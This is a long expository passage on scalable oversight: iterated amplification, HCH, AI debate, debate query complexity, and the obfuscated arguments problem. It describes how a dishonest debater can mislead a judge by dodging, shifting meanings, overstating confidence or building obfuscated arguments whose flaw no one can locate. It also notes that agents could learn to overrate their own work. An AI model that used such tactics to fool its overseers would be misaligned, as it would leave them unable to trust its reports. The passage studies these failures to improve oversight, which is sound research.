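Because the overseer only ever splits a claim once, each extra level adds one round of training instead of tripling the work. If 1,000 examples per round were enough, the overseer would handle 11,000 questions for ten levels and 21,000 for twenty. The full tree has 59,049 leaves at ten levels and about 3.5 billion at twenty. The finished model could also judge new claims of the same type without further judgement queries.

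Christiano and colleagues run the rounds together as one continuous process, and use a second model to reduce the person's work further. Four things happen in parallel:

1. The person answers sampled questions with the main model's help, and the researchers record every subquestion and final answer.
2. A second model, the human predictor, learns to reproduce the person's decisions.
3. The predictor takes the person's place and answers many more questions with the main model's help.
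4. The main model learns from these questions and answers.

At first the main model answers at random, so the person can answer only questions that need no help. The model learns to copy those answers, which lets the person answer slightly harder questions.

If the imitation were perfect, the model would behave like a person who can consult copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies. Christiano calls this idealised tree HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH".

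### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five algorithmic tasks. They used a hand-written program in place of the person and counted how often they called it.

| Task | Question for the model | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Expression evaluation | The value of one variable in a list of 64 assignments | 6,000 |
| Permutation powering | Where an element ends up after up to 63 applications of a permutation | 7,000 |
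| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that fit a pattern | 10,000 |
| Union find | The label of the group that contains a given point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network of 64 | 24,000 |

To find where an element ends up after 63 applications of a permutation, the program queries the model for its position after 31 applications, queries it again for the position 31 applications later, and looks up the last step. Fully expanded, this recursion makes 63 lookups. The trained model produces the answer directly and may use a different method from the program's.

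Supervised learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples on the same tasks. Amplification needed only thousands of calls to the program, though it used about twice as much computation per question and learned at worst modestly more slowly. Splitting a question is much simpler than answering it, so the predictor could learn to split questions from few examples.

However, the totals exclude the answers to leaf questions, such as where the permutation sends a given element. The program was given the correct answer whenever it asked one. In most real tasks, an overseer would have to supply those answers or a model would have to learn them. The researchers also noted that the experiments don't show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks at all.

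### Trees that nobody intends to write out

The research non-profit Ought studied the human side of the problem in 2018 under the name factored cognition. In its scheme, each person spends a short time, such as 15 minutes, on one question without seeing the rest of the tree. Some decompositions make sense at every step but produce a tree far too large to carry out. Examples include working out a probability by listing every possible outcome, and working out what a sentence means by combining the meanings of all possible pairs of its phrases. Ought's researchers accepted this exponential growth because they expected a trained model to replace the tree before anyone had to run it.

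They also noted that automating most of the individual steps would not be enough. If a model handled 90% of the leaves in a majority tree, the overseer would still have to answer about 5,900 at ten levels and 349 million at twenty. The model has to replace entire subtrees, and learn to do so from training data that doesn't itself grow exponentially.

A trained model cannot stand in for every subtree. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* gives the example of chess, which an HCH tree could play perfectly by exploring every possible continuation. No model trained by amplification could, because distillation only works when there is a faster way to reach the tree's answer.

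### What the saving rests on

Let V(c) be the verdict that the full tree below a claim c would give, and X(c) the model's verdict. If X(c) = V(c) for every subclaim c of a larger claim, an overseer who combines the model's answers reaches the full tree's verdict on the larger claim. The overseer can combine answers this way for only a sample of claims at each level. For the rest, the model must reproduce V(c) even though nobody has expanded the tree below c.

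A trained model can stand in for a branch only if the wording of a question helps predict its answer. In a split labelling drawn at random, the labels the overseer has read reveal too little about the rest. A model trained on them would be subject to the same lower bound as the lone overseer, which is 13,611 queries for a check without errors. Amplification avoids that bound by dropping the assumption that the overseer's judgement is a black box with no pattern to learn.

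The training questions also have to cover the subquestions that arise as questions are broken down. In the 2018 experiments, the researchers chose the questions so that every subquestion had a reasonable chance of appearing in training. For open-ended questions, the system's designer would have to build a set of training questions with that coverage.

### How small errors spread

Suppose that at every level the model has an independent 1% chance of returning the opposite of the verdict it should imitate.

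Under AND, the overseer recognises a true claim only if the model reports all three subclaims correctly. With a 1% error rate at the leaves, the overseer errs one level up with probability 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97%. The model's errors in imitating the overseer raise this to 3.9%. As long as the errors are small, each level roughly triples them.

Under majority, the effect depends on how the subclaims divide. If the model errs on a subclaim with probability e, the overseer's error is 3e² − 2e³ when all three subclaims agree and 2e − 3e² + 2e³ when they split two to one. In the unanimous case one slip does no harm. In a split, a slip on either of the two subclaims in the majority usually changes the verdict, so small errors roughly double at each level. Adding the model's 1% slips at every level gives these error rates:

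| Levels above the leaves | AND, all subclaims true | Majority, unanimous | Majority, split labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% | 1.03% | 2.9% |
| 3 | 32% | 1.03% | 13% |
| 5 | 96% | 1.03% | 31% |
| 10 | 99% | 1.03% | 49% |

After ten levels, the model labels nearly every true AND as false, and on a split labelling its verdict is about as accurate as a coin toss. On the unanimous tree, errors stay under control as long as the model makes a mistake less than one time in six. Hajek and Weller proved in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas* that one in six is also the exact limit for computing reliably with formulas built from error-prone three-input gates.

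For the root of a split labelling to be wrong only 1% of the time, the model could err on only about one in 205,000 questions at each level. For a true AND, the limit is one in 8.9 million. Confirming the first rate with 95% confidence would take about 600,000 test questions without an error, ten times as many as the tree has leaves. That much testing makes sense only if the model will judge many trees.

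Asking each subquestion three times and taking the majority answer would reduce a random error rate of 1% to about 0.03%. It doesn't help when the model makes the same mistake every time, and it raises the error rate on questions the model usually gets wrong. Because one model answers all the subquestions, it may also misjudge several similar ones for the same reason, even when all three answers to each one agree.

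Christiano and colleagues observed a mild form of this accumulation in the permutation task. Their system's accuracy fell slightly with each additional level of depth, because each answer required several correct answers from the level below. However, the tree was only about five levels deep, and the lookups at its leaves were always correct.

### Recursive training in 2025 and 2026

Recent language models can pass parts of a task to copies of themselves, and several groups now train them to do it well. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) does this on a small scale by training a model with 8 billion parameters to imitate the filtered work of one with 480 billion. Most later methods use rewards. In *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability* (2026), a model proposes subproblems and solves them, and its reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct.

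In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) run the whole tree and reward each copy of the model for its own subtask. They trained a model on crafting puzzles with recipes four to six levels deep, then tested it on recipes seven to nine levels deep. It solved 88% of these by delegating, up to ten levels down, while a model trained to work alone solved 20%. On the hard puzzles that both solved, the delegating model took 694 steps on average, compared with 252 for the model working alone. Skill at splitting tasks carried over to deeper trees, but the computation still grew with the tree. Amplification is supposed to produce a model that no longer needs the tree.

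In the crafting puzzles, a program can check every subtask. On other tasks, Gandhi and colleagues used a second language model as the judge. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces the need for such a judge. The model writes weighted success criteria for each subtask before handing it over, and later scores the result against them. The outside judge helps only in training the model to write criteria, by checking that they rank successful attempts above failed ones. Lyu and colleagues don't use the final reward for this, because the model could then learn to write criteria that overrate its own work. On two benchmarks, the method scored 5.4 and 13.1 points higher than earlier recursive agents.

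Running full trees during training takes a lot of compute, and Gandhi and colleagues list substitutes that need less as an open problem. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) uses one such substitute. Its training examples teach a model to solve one task in a chain and pass the rest to a new copy, with a program supplying the copy's answer. As in amplification, each example covers a single level. But the program's answers are correct by construction, so this training avoids the hard part of amplification, where the answers come from a model that may be wrong.

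### Finding an answer and recognising one

Amplification in its 2018 form trains a model by imitation, while debate trains one by rewarding it for winning. After the debate proposal appeared, the cryptographer Wei Dai asked about the practical pros and cons of the two methods. Geoffrey Irving replied that it was too early to say, but that debate could work with much shallower trees. A person may struggle to think of the subquestion that exposes a flaw, but in a debate the opponent looks for it.

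In a debate over which of 1,024 holiday destinations is best, Alice names one, Bob names a rival, and the judge compares the two. An amplification tree that compares destinations two at a time needs ten levels. Irving (2019), in *Safety at OpenAI*, described the difference in terms of complexity theory. For a fixed number of steps n, amplification can solve only problems that are solvable in polynomial time, while debate reaches the n-th level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes that most theorists believe to be much harder. If the number of steps may grow polynomially with the size of the question, the two methods are equally powerful.

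Irving thought the advantage of imitation was that it keeps the model closer to what a human would do. Neither he nor Christiano wanted to rely heavily on this, and Irving doubted that imitation alone would be enough.

Dai then gave an example from cryptography. Suppose the task is to design a secure cipher, and one subtask is to try to break a candidate. It seemed to Dai that with imitation, the overseer would have to be an expert codebreaker to know how to build a tree of subquestions that leads to an attack. With rewards, the overseer would only have to recognise a successful attack.

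Christiano disagreed that imitation required such expertise. The overseer could ask the model for two attempts at the task, add a random candidate, and pick the best of the three. Over many rounds, this copies trial-and-error learning, takes roughly as much computation, and has the same dangers. Christiano also expected later versions of amplification to use rewards, with the overseer asking subquestions to decide which of two answers is better.

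Christiano thought debate's main advantage was in how it chooses subquestions. Amplification trains on a sample of them, so an error deep in the tree may never come up. A debater who gains from exposing that error has a reason to steer the argument towards it.

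## How little must a judge look at if the debaters can solve everything?

In the debate protocol that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, Bob gains by exposing Alice's errors. Alice states a claim and labels each of its subclaims true or false. Bob picks a subclaim whose label he says is wrong, Alice labels the subclaims one level below it, and Bob picks again. After d rounds they reach a leaf, and the judge decides the debate by answering that one question.

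### One path down the tree

Suppose Alice says the root of the ten-level majority tree is true when it is false. In each round the judge checks that the majority of her labels matches the claim she is defending, so she has to label at least two subclaims true. At most one subclaim is actually true, so Bob can pick a false one that she labelled true. Alice is then in the same position one level down. After ten rounds she is defending a false leaf as true, and the judge's own answer for that leaf contradicts her.

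If the root is true, Alice labels every subclaim correctly, so whichever label Bob picks is correct, and after ten rounds the judge agrees with her about the leaf. The honest debater therefore always wins, whether the root is true or false. The judge answers one leaf question, while a lone overseer needs to answer at least 13,611 on the hardest labellings.

Any proof of the root has to include at least 1,024 leaves, yet the judge sees only one. Suppose that in each of ten rounds, Alice names two subclaims that she says are true, and Bob picks which one to debate next. Across all the paths the debate might take, Alice's choices pick out 1,024 leaves, which together would prove the root if they were all true. Bob can steer the debate to any of these leaves, so if even one is false, he can show it to the judge.

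Alice has to commit to her labels before Bob picks a subclaim. Otherwise, she could change them to abandon whichever false subclaim he chose and defend another. Irving and colleagues measured the value of commitment in an experiment with handwritten digits. Two programs saw an image and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a small neural network that saw only those pixels. One program argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and both could test thousands of continuations on the judge before each move.

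Given six random non-zero pixels, the judge recognised 59.4% of the digits. When the debaters chose the six pixels and the liar had to name its digit in advance, the correct digit won on 88.9% of the images. Without that commitment, the correct digit won on only 74.4%, because the liar could switch to whichever wrong digit fit the pixels.

### Debate and PSPACE

To find out how hard a question such a judge could settle, Irving and colleagues replaced the judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They put no limit on the debaters' computing power.

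If H has to answer a question q alone, it can handle the problems in the class P. If Alice may offer a solution x for H to check, H can handle NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The answer to q is then yes if H accepts some x, written ∃x H(q, x). If Bob may reply with y, the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which means Alice needs an x that H accepts whatever Bob replies.

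Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". In the holiday debate, Alice might name Alaska and Bob might name Bali. Alice then objects that a passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes two weeks. Alice has a winning strategy if there is a destination such that, for every rival destination, there is an objection that holds up against every reply.

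If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debates can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, which are those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues write this result as DEBATE = PSPACE.

A computer with polynomial memory can work out who wins a debate under perfect play. It goes through the possible debates one at a time, storing only the current one and which moves it has already tried at each turn. This can take exponential time.

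For the other direction, a computer with m bits of memory can run for at most 2^m steps before it returns to an earlier state and starts to loop. Alice states what the memory contains at the end of the run and halfway through. If the final state is wrong, at least one half of the run contains an error, and Bob says which half. Alice then states what the memory contains in the middle of that half. After about m rounds of this, a single step remains, and the judge checks it.

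Irving and colleagues use the same halving method to count prime numbers. Suppose the question is how many primes there are up to 2^1000. Alice gives that number and the number of primes up to half that limit, and Bob says which half of the range she has miscounted. After about a thousand rounds, the range contains one number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Until then, the judge only adds and subtracts, whereas the best direct counting method the paper cites takes about 2^500 steps.

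The idea predates AI debate. Li and colleagues trace it to 1981 work by Chandra and colleagues on alternating Turing machines, in which all-powerful provers try to convince a polynomial-time verifier.

The halving method works only for deterministic computations. If each step of a simulation includes random noise, a dishonest Alice can choose the noise so that every step looks plausible but the outcome is extremely unlikely. Fixing the random numbers in advance would solve this in theory, but Irving and colleagues doubted that real systems could learn to play the resulting game. They also called the comparison with complexity classes an analogy and did not expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

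### Counting the bits that the judge reads

A judge who runs in polynomial time may still have a lot to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask how much of a debate the judge must look at. They consider a function f that takes n input bits and returns true or false. For the ten-level majority tree, the input is the list of 59,049 leaf labels, and f returns the truth value of the root.

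Everyone knows f, and the debaters also know the input x. Alice argues that f(x) is true and Bob argues that it is false. They take turns writing bits for as long as the rules specify. The judge then reads bits one at a time from the input or the transcript, choosing each one based on those already read, and names a winner. The rules must allow the honest debater to win against any opponent.

The debate query complexity, DQC(f), is the smallest number of bits ℓ for which such a debate exists, however long its transcript.

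One sentence in the paper's definitions describes the input x as unknown to the provers, which must be a slip. The formal conditions let each debater's strategy depend on x, and a later passage states that both debaters see it. The proofs also need this, because if a long AND has one false leaf, Bob can't point to it without seeing the leaves.

The lower bound comes from counting the queries the judge might make. A judge who reads ℓ bits follows a flowchart with one possible first query, at most two possible second queries, at most four possible third queries, and so on, for a total of at most 2^ℓ − 1. Every input bit that can affect the answer must be read by at least one of these queries.

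Suppose one such bit were missing. There are two inputs that differ only in this bit and have different answers. For any given transcript, the judge would reach the same verdict on both, so the same debater could force a win on both, and one of those wins would be wrong. Hence n is at most 2^ℓ − 1, and ℓ must be greater than log₂ n. For the ten-level majority tree, the judge has to read at least 16 bits.

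### Walking down the circuit

The upper bounds depend on how easily a Boolean circuit can compute f. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which combines two signals into one. The majority of a, b and c takes four gates:

(a AND b) OR (c AND (a OR b)).

The longest path through this formula passes through three gates, so its depth is 3. Replacing each of the 29,524 majorities in the ten-level tree with a copy of the formula gives a circuit with 118,096 gates and a depth of 30.

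Alice and Bob can debate the root by walking down this circuit from the output, which Alice says is true. At each OR gate, Alice points to an input, since a true OR gate has at least one true input. At each AND gate, Bob points to an input, since a false AND gate has at least one false input. Whichever debater is right about a gate can stay right about the next one.

Each of these choices takes one bit. After at most 30 of them the walk arrives at a leaf, and Alice wins if that leaf is true. The judge reads up to 31 bits in total, and for circuits of AND and OR gates in general,

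DQC(f) ≤ depth + 1.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues adapted this walk from a game that Karchmer and Wigderson devised to study circuit depth. In that game, one player holds an input on which f is false, the other holds an input on which f is true, and they have to find a position where the inputs differ. The number of bits they must exchange equals the depth of the shallowest circuit for f.

The bound is weak for circuits that are deep but not especially large. If n is a million and the circuit has depth n and n² gates, the judge may have to read a million and one bits.

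### Cross-examination

In a different method, the amount the judge reads depends on the logarithm of the circuit's size rather than on its depth. Alice writes down the output of every gate, Bob names one gate to challenge, and the judge reads that gate's number, its output and its two inputs. Bob wins if the output doesn't follow from the inputs, or if he named the final gate and Alice's entry there contradicts her claim. Otherwise Alice wins.

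If Alice's claim is correct, she writes down the true value of every gate and Bob can find no error. If her claim is false, at least one entry must be wrong, because a fully correct list would end in a value that contradicts her. Bob goes through the circuit from the inputs upwards and names the first gate with a wrong entry. Both of its inputs are correct, because they come earlier, so the judge can see the mistake by reading just three bits: the two inputs and the gate's entry.

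In 2018, Irving and colleagues described a similar exchange about a proof thousands of pages long, in which a debater says the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The debater cannot then switch to another lemma if this one turns out to be sound.

A circuit with s gates needs log₂ s bits to number them, which gives

DQC(f) ≤ log₂ s + 3.

With n² gates and a million input bits, the judge now reads 43 bits instead of a million and one. For the ten-level majority tree, which has 118,096 gates, Bob's number takes 17 bits and the judge reads 20.

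The judge can save one more bit by treating each majority of three as a single gate. Bob then names one of 29,524 claims, which takes 15 bits, and the judge reads the claim's entry and its three inputs. The total is 19 bits, so DQC for this tree is between 16 and 19.

The next table shows how these numbers grow with the tree. Its last row gives the worst-case number of leaves for the best known method without debaters.

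| | 10 levels | 20 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Bits the judge must read, lower bound | 16 | 32 |
| Cross-examination with majority gates | 19 | 35 |
| Cross-examination with two-input gates | 20 | 36 |
| Walking down the circuit | 31 | 61 |
| Entries that Alice writes, two-input gates | 118,096 | about 7.0 billion |
| Leaves that a lone overseer reads | 17,125 | about 292 million |

The judge's reading grows in proportion to the depth, at less than two bits per level for cross-examination. Alice's transcript triples with every level.

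Naming a gate requires the judge to read the fewest bits, but if every leaf is a question for a human, a gate just above the leaves can require two judgement queries, or three with majority gates. Walking down the circuit takes 31 bits but never more than one judgement query. If Alice also writes down her answers to the leaf questions, so that Bob can dispute them, the judge needs at most 21 bits and one judgement query.

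### Everything that debate can decide

The debaters can also apply cross-examination to the judge's own calculation. Suppose an ordinary debate ends with a long transcript that a judge would have to study to reach a verdict. If a circuit with m gates computes this verdict, Alice can write out the value of every gate and Bob can name one that is wrong. A new judge then needs to read only log₂ m + 3 bits to reach the same verdict.

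Applying the method a second time doesn't further reduce the number of bits the judge reads. A judge who reads ℓ bits may need a circuit of about 2^ℓ gates, so the new count can be as high as ℓ + 3.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues used this result to prove that the functions with a DQC of O(log n), meaning at most a constant multiple of log n, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. The suffix "/poly" means that the algorithm may use a hint of polynomial length, which must be the same for all inputs of the same length. Circuits already allow this, because each input length can have its own circuit.

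One half of the proof starts from a problem in PSPACE/poly. Some debate of polynomial length decides it, with a judge whose circuit has a polynomial number of gates, say n^a. Cross-examination then reduces what the judge must read to a·log₂ n + 3 bits.

The other half starts from a judge who reads at most a·log₂ n bits. The judge's flowchart has fewer than n^a positions, and the debaters can skip any round that doesn't appear in it. If an honest debater needs to know what the opponent would have written in a skipped round, they can imagine an arbitrary reply and continue. This shortens the debate to a polynomial number of rounds. The flowchart fits in a polynomial-size table, which serves as the hint. The result is an ordinary polynomial-length debate with advice, so the problem is in PSPACE/poly.

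For an input of n = 1 million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' upper bound on the number of queries rises with the size of the circuit, from 23 for a circuit with n gates to 43 for one with n² and 63 for one with n³. These numbers are all O(log n) and small compared with a million. The paper concludes that such an input requires only around 20 queries, regardless of how complex the problem is. But 20 is the base-2 logarithm of a million, rounded up, which is the minimum for any function that depends on all its input bits. The upper bound for n³ gates is three times as high.

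### Why random choices hardly help

With randomness, a lone overseer can skip more than two thirds of the leaves in the ten-level majority tree. In a debate, a judge who may err a third of the time must read at least log₂ n − 3 bits, which is 13 instead of 16 for this tree.

The proof uses pairs of inputs that differ in a single bit and have different answers, with one pair for each of the n positions. For each pair, Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct a transcript that could occur with either input. Alice writes what she would honestly write if the answer were true, and Bob writes what he would honestly write if it were false. One of them is lying in each case, and the judge can tell which only by reading the bit where the two inputs differ.

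A flowchart with fewer than log₂ n − 3 queries contains fewer than n/8 positions. For at least seven eighths of the pairs, the judge never reads the crucial bit and gives both inputs the same verdict. One of the two verdicts is wrong, so the error rate is at least 7/16, which is more than a third. Picking a flowchart at random doesn't help, since every flowchart this short is wrong at least that often.

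For functions in PSPACE/poly, the deterministic upper bound is a constant multiple of log n, so randomness can improve only the constant. But the theorem covers a fairly narrow kind of randomised judge. The debate must already work with a deterministic judge, and the randomised judge must reproduce that judge's verdicts with fewer queries.

### A lower bound that would settle more than debate

Raising the lower bound by a few queries would be a major result in circuit complexity. Suppose someone proved that a function in NP needs at least log₂ n + 6 queries. Cross-examination needs at most log₂ s + 3 queries for a function computed by a circuit with s gates, so log₂ s would have to be at least log₂ n + 3, and any circuit for the function would need at least 8n gates.

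Brown-Cohen and colleagues state the result this way, but they ignore rounding. Bob's gate number takes a whole number of bits, which can add almost one to log₂ s. Correcting for this weakens the conclusion to more than 4n gates.

Even that would narrowly beat the current record for circuits with arbitrary two-input gates, which is a lower bound of 4n − O(log n) for a function in P. *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (Yianni and Allahyar, 2026) attributes this bound to a paper that Mishra and Santhanam revised on 3 November 2026. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2026) credits the same pair with 3.5n.

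Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare against an older lower bound of about 5n, but it applies only to circuits without XOR gates. Cross-examination allows any two-input gate, so the relevant bound is 4n. A lower bound of log₂ n + 7 queries would clearly exceed both, since it would imply that circuits need more than 8n gates even after rounding.

These records are far below what theorists believe to be true. A counting argument shows that most functions need exponentially many gates, but according to *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026), nobody has identified a function in NP that needs even 10n gates. For 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in NP, Yianni and Allahyar's new bound is about 2.43n under their encoding.

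Chukhin and colleagues also describe the first lower bound for the class E^NP that grows faster than n. E^NP is much larger than P because it allows exponential time and the help of an NP solver. The bound follows from a 3-SAT algorithm that OpenAI found, and shows that some problem in E^NP needs circuits with at least a constant times n·√(log n) gates. For a million input bits, √(log₂ n) is about 4.5, which adds only about two to log₂ s. On this logarithmic scale, a large difference in a problem's difficulty makes a small difference to the number of bits.

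### How much oversight the small numbers buy

According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the human effort a debate requires grows with log n and not with the complexity of the task. This is true of effort as they define it, but in the ten-level majority tree, 17 of the 20 bits only identify which gate to look at, and the judge checks the other three. The lower bound also comes from identifying a position, because it takes about log₂ n bits to single out one of n. DQC therefore mostly measures how many bits it takes to identify a position, and is of little use for measuring how hard it is to judge what is there.

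The debaters do the remaining work. Bob may still have to work out all 59,049 leaves to find a single false one. With n = 1 million input bits and a circuit of n² gates, an honest Alice has to write a transcript a trillion bits long, of which the judge reads 43 bits.

Halving keeps the transcript short, but the debaters still have to do the work. To count the primes up to 2^1000, Alice writes only about a thousand numbers, but she has to know each of them. In their paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues object that the 2018 framework relies on an honest debater who can simulate a computation for an exponential number of steps.

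Compressing the judge's own calculation also requires that both debaters know a circuit for it. A combining rule such as majority has one, but a black-box judgement does not. Cross-examination can therefore replace the mechanical parts of the judge's work, but any human answers those parts depend on still require judgement queries. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list opaque judges among their open problems.

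They also leave open whether logarithmic reading is still possible when the debaters have limited computing power, and whether it occurs in debates between real language models. Their proofs assume that Bob always finds the first wrong gate. If he can't find it and names a correct gate instead, the judge still reads 20 bits, finds no mistake, and declares Alice the winner.

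## What happens when neither debater can find the flaw?

So far, an honest Bob has either known every answer or been able to work it out. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano's team at OpenAI ran debates between people that showed what can happen when an honest debater can't work out the answer.

### Debates about physics problems

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020), in *Writeup*, describe debates between two people who understood physics, in front of a judge who didn't. The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One asks whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater defended the correct answer honestly, and the other defended a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

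Free-form debates were not reliable enough, even with able judges who spent about an hour on them. The researchers kept finding ways for a dishonest debater to escape, and changed the rules to block them:

- Dishonest debaters dodged questions. The new rules limited an argument to a few short claims, 250 characters in all, and each round dealt with a single disputed claim from the round before.
- They exploited ambiguity. One used "the iceberg" to mean either the ice alone or the ice and the air inside it, depending on which claim was under attack. The researchers let a debater question a copy of the opponent, saved when the opponent made the statement, which could not know which meaning would later be convenient. They called this cross-examination, but it is different from naming a gate in a circuit. Among people, a teammate who had seen only the earlier rounds could play the copy.
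- They could keep returning to the same irrelevant point. Choosing the next claim therefore cost a small part of the debater's score, which an honest debater could win back by exposing a mistake.
- They overstated their confidence. If an honest debater gives a claim a 98% chance and a dishonest one gives it 99.99%, the second looks better 98% of the time. The researchers switched to a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities on average.

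The fee for choosing a claim helps only a debater who knows where the mistake is. In one debate, about how far water squirts from two pipes, Barnes played both sides. She believed that without friction the distances had to be equal, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she argued that one pipe squirts farther, using Bernoulli's principle (pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster). She was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she couldn't find the faulty step.

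Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (December 2020). In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false and that a few steps must be wrong, but neither knows which, and there are too many steps to find the flawed ones by trial and error. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could construct such an argument for every physics question they had studied.

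The evidence for this is a set of examples that the researchers wrote and inspected themselves. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes said that they had not robustly shown the effect by experiment. They also had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

### A factor that nobody can locate

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with prime numbers. Suppose N is the product of two large secret primes, and Alice claims that N is prime. If N had a factor other than 1 and itself, the smallest one would be at most √N, so she can argue as follows:

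1. She divides the numbers from 2 to √N into q intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of N. If all q subclaims were true, N would be prime, so the combining rule is AND.
2. Bob picks an interval to dispute.
3. Alice divides it into q smaller intervals and makes the same claim about each.
4. They continue until the interval contains a single number, and the judge checks whether it divides N.

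One of the first q subclaims is false, because one interval contains the smaller prime. Bob can be sure of this without finding the prime. If N were a prime above 2, 2^(N−1) would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by N. For N = 91 the remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test refines this idea and is fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits. Nobody knows a comparably fast way to find the factors, and the security of RSA encryption depends on this.

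Alice can run the test too, so both debaters know that her argument fails somewhere. Getting down to single numbers would take 646 levels of three-way splits for RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. The judge would still have to do only one division, but if Bob guesses at every level, his chance of reaching the factor is about 1 in 10^308.

Alice can do this without a famous hard problem. Barnes and Christiano also give a method in formal logic, where P ⇒ Q means "P implies Q" and is false only if P is true and Q is false. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement X that seems equally likely to be true or false, and argues for both X and X ⇒ F. One of these must be false. She then defends each in the same way, using two more uncertain statements, Y and Z.

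| Alice's step | When it is false |
|---|---|
| Y ⇒ X | X is false and Y is true |
| (Y ⇒ X) ⇒ X | X and Y are both false |
| Z ⇒ (X ⇒ F) | X and Z are both true |
| (Z ⇒ (X ⇒ F)) ⇒ (X ⇒ F) | X is true and Z is false |

Exactly one of the four steps is false, and neither debater can tell which without knowing X, Y and Z. Ten levels of this produce 1,024 steps, only one of them false. In a physics debate, Alice would similarly choose subclaims that sound like an honest debater's but have about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong.

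### The saving moves to the number of debates

Suppose the tree with ten levels and 59,049 leaves combines its subclaims by AND, and exactly one leaf is false. A Bob who guesses has a one-in-three chance of choosing correctly in each round, so he reaches the false leaf with probability

(1/3)^10 = 1/59,049,

or q^(−d) in general. Each debate costs one judgement query, but it takes 59,049 debates on average to expose Alice, and about 177,000 to be 95% sure of doing so. The overseer would do better without the debaters, since reading the leaves in random order takes only 29,525 queries on average.

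In the ten-level majority tree, Bob's chance is also 1 in 59,049 in the worst case if he picks blindly among all three subclaims at each level. He can do better by picking only among the subclaims that Alice labels true. When she defends a false claim, at least half of the subclaims she labels true are false, so his chance after ten rounds is at least 1 in 1,024. Exposing her then takes far fewer queries than a lone overseer needs, but the number still doubles with every level.

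Alice may even make her error disappear as the debate proceeds. Barnes and colleagues describe a count over a large range, where both debaters know the total but can only estimate the counts for most smaller parts. If Alice overstates the total by 1,000, she can add about 500 to her estimate for each half. Bob has to choose a half at random, and each further split halves the excess. After ten splits the excess is about one, and after a few more, the part Bob has reached probably contains no mistake. The halving method for counting primes has the same weakness if the debaters can only estimate the counts.

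### What Bob knows

Bob can lead the judge to the flaw in one debate if he knows where it is. If he knows only that a flaw exists, he can say so, but the judge cannot check. In each of the AND tree's ten rounds, he would also have to pay the fee for choosing a claim, and he would win only one debate in 59,049. Unless the fee is below about 1/590,000 of the prize for winning, he loses less by not challenging Alice.

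Bob may also not know that the argument is flawed. Mathematicians have believed some incorrect proofs for years. Barnes and Christiano wanted debate to bring out what a model knows, so we can't expect it to help when neither debater knows the answer. An obfuscated argument is a worse failure by that standard, because Alice wins even though both debaters know that the conclusion is false.

Iterated amplification has a similar problem. In a comment on the 2020 post, Barnes explained that a decomposition may include questions the model can't answer, and that an overseer can't always tell such a decomposition from a good one without expanding the whole tree of subquestions.

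Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that debate can decide everything in PSPACE, but only if the debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano hoped that trained models would have internal shortcuts clever enough to make up for their limits, but came to consider this too optimistic. If the debaters run in polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which covers problems where a debater can write a polynomial-length proof that a randomised checker can verify. Li and colleagues also note that finding the flawed subproblem may take far more computation than creating the subproblems did.

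### Why the judge can't tell the difference

If the judge rejected any large argument that Bob insists is flawed, a dishonest Bob could defeat an honest Alice. Suppose she correctly claims that N is not prime and supports this with a proof that the Miller–Rabin test is reliable. Bob can reply that one of her steps must be wrong, although he doesn't know which, and an honest Bob facing an obfuscated argument would say the same. If the judge believes Alice whenever Bob can't locate a flaw, the debate loses soundness, and if the judge believes Bob, it loses completeness.

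Spot checks don't help much, because nearly every step of an obfuscated argument passes, as every step of an honest one does. If one of 59,049 leaves is false, a judge who checks 100 random leaves finds no error 99.8% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano did not think the prime-number example would defeat debate, because the proof that the test works is fairly short and an honest Alice could argue that Bob would have found any mistake in it. Their physics arguments were harder to tell apart. Two honest ones had around 30 claims each with less than half the tree written out. The debaters' probabilities for the leaves differed by at most about four percentage points (100% versus 96%), and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

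An obfuscated argument does not reflect how Alice reached her answer, but this is often true of honest arguments too. A physicist may see the answer by instinct and then have to build a much longer argument that a layperson can follow. One commenter suggested holding a debate about whether an argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that an expert's suspicion might rest only on experience with many similar problems and a sense that this approach would get messy, which is a kind of knowledge that debate is poor at checking.

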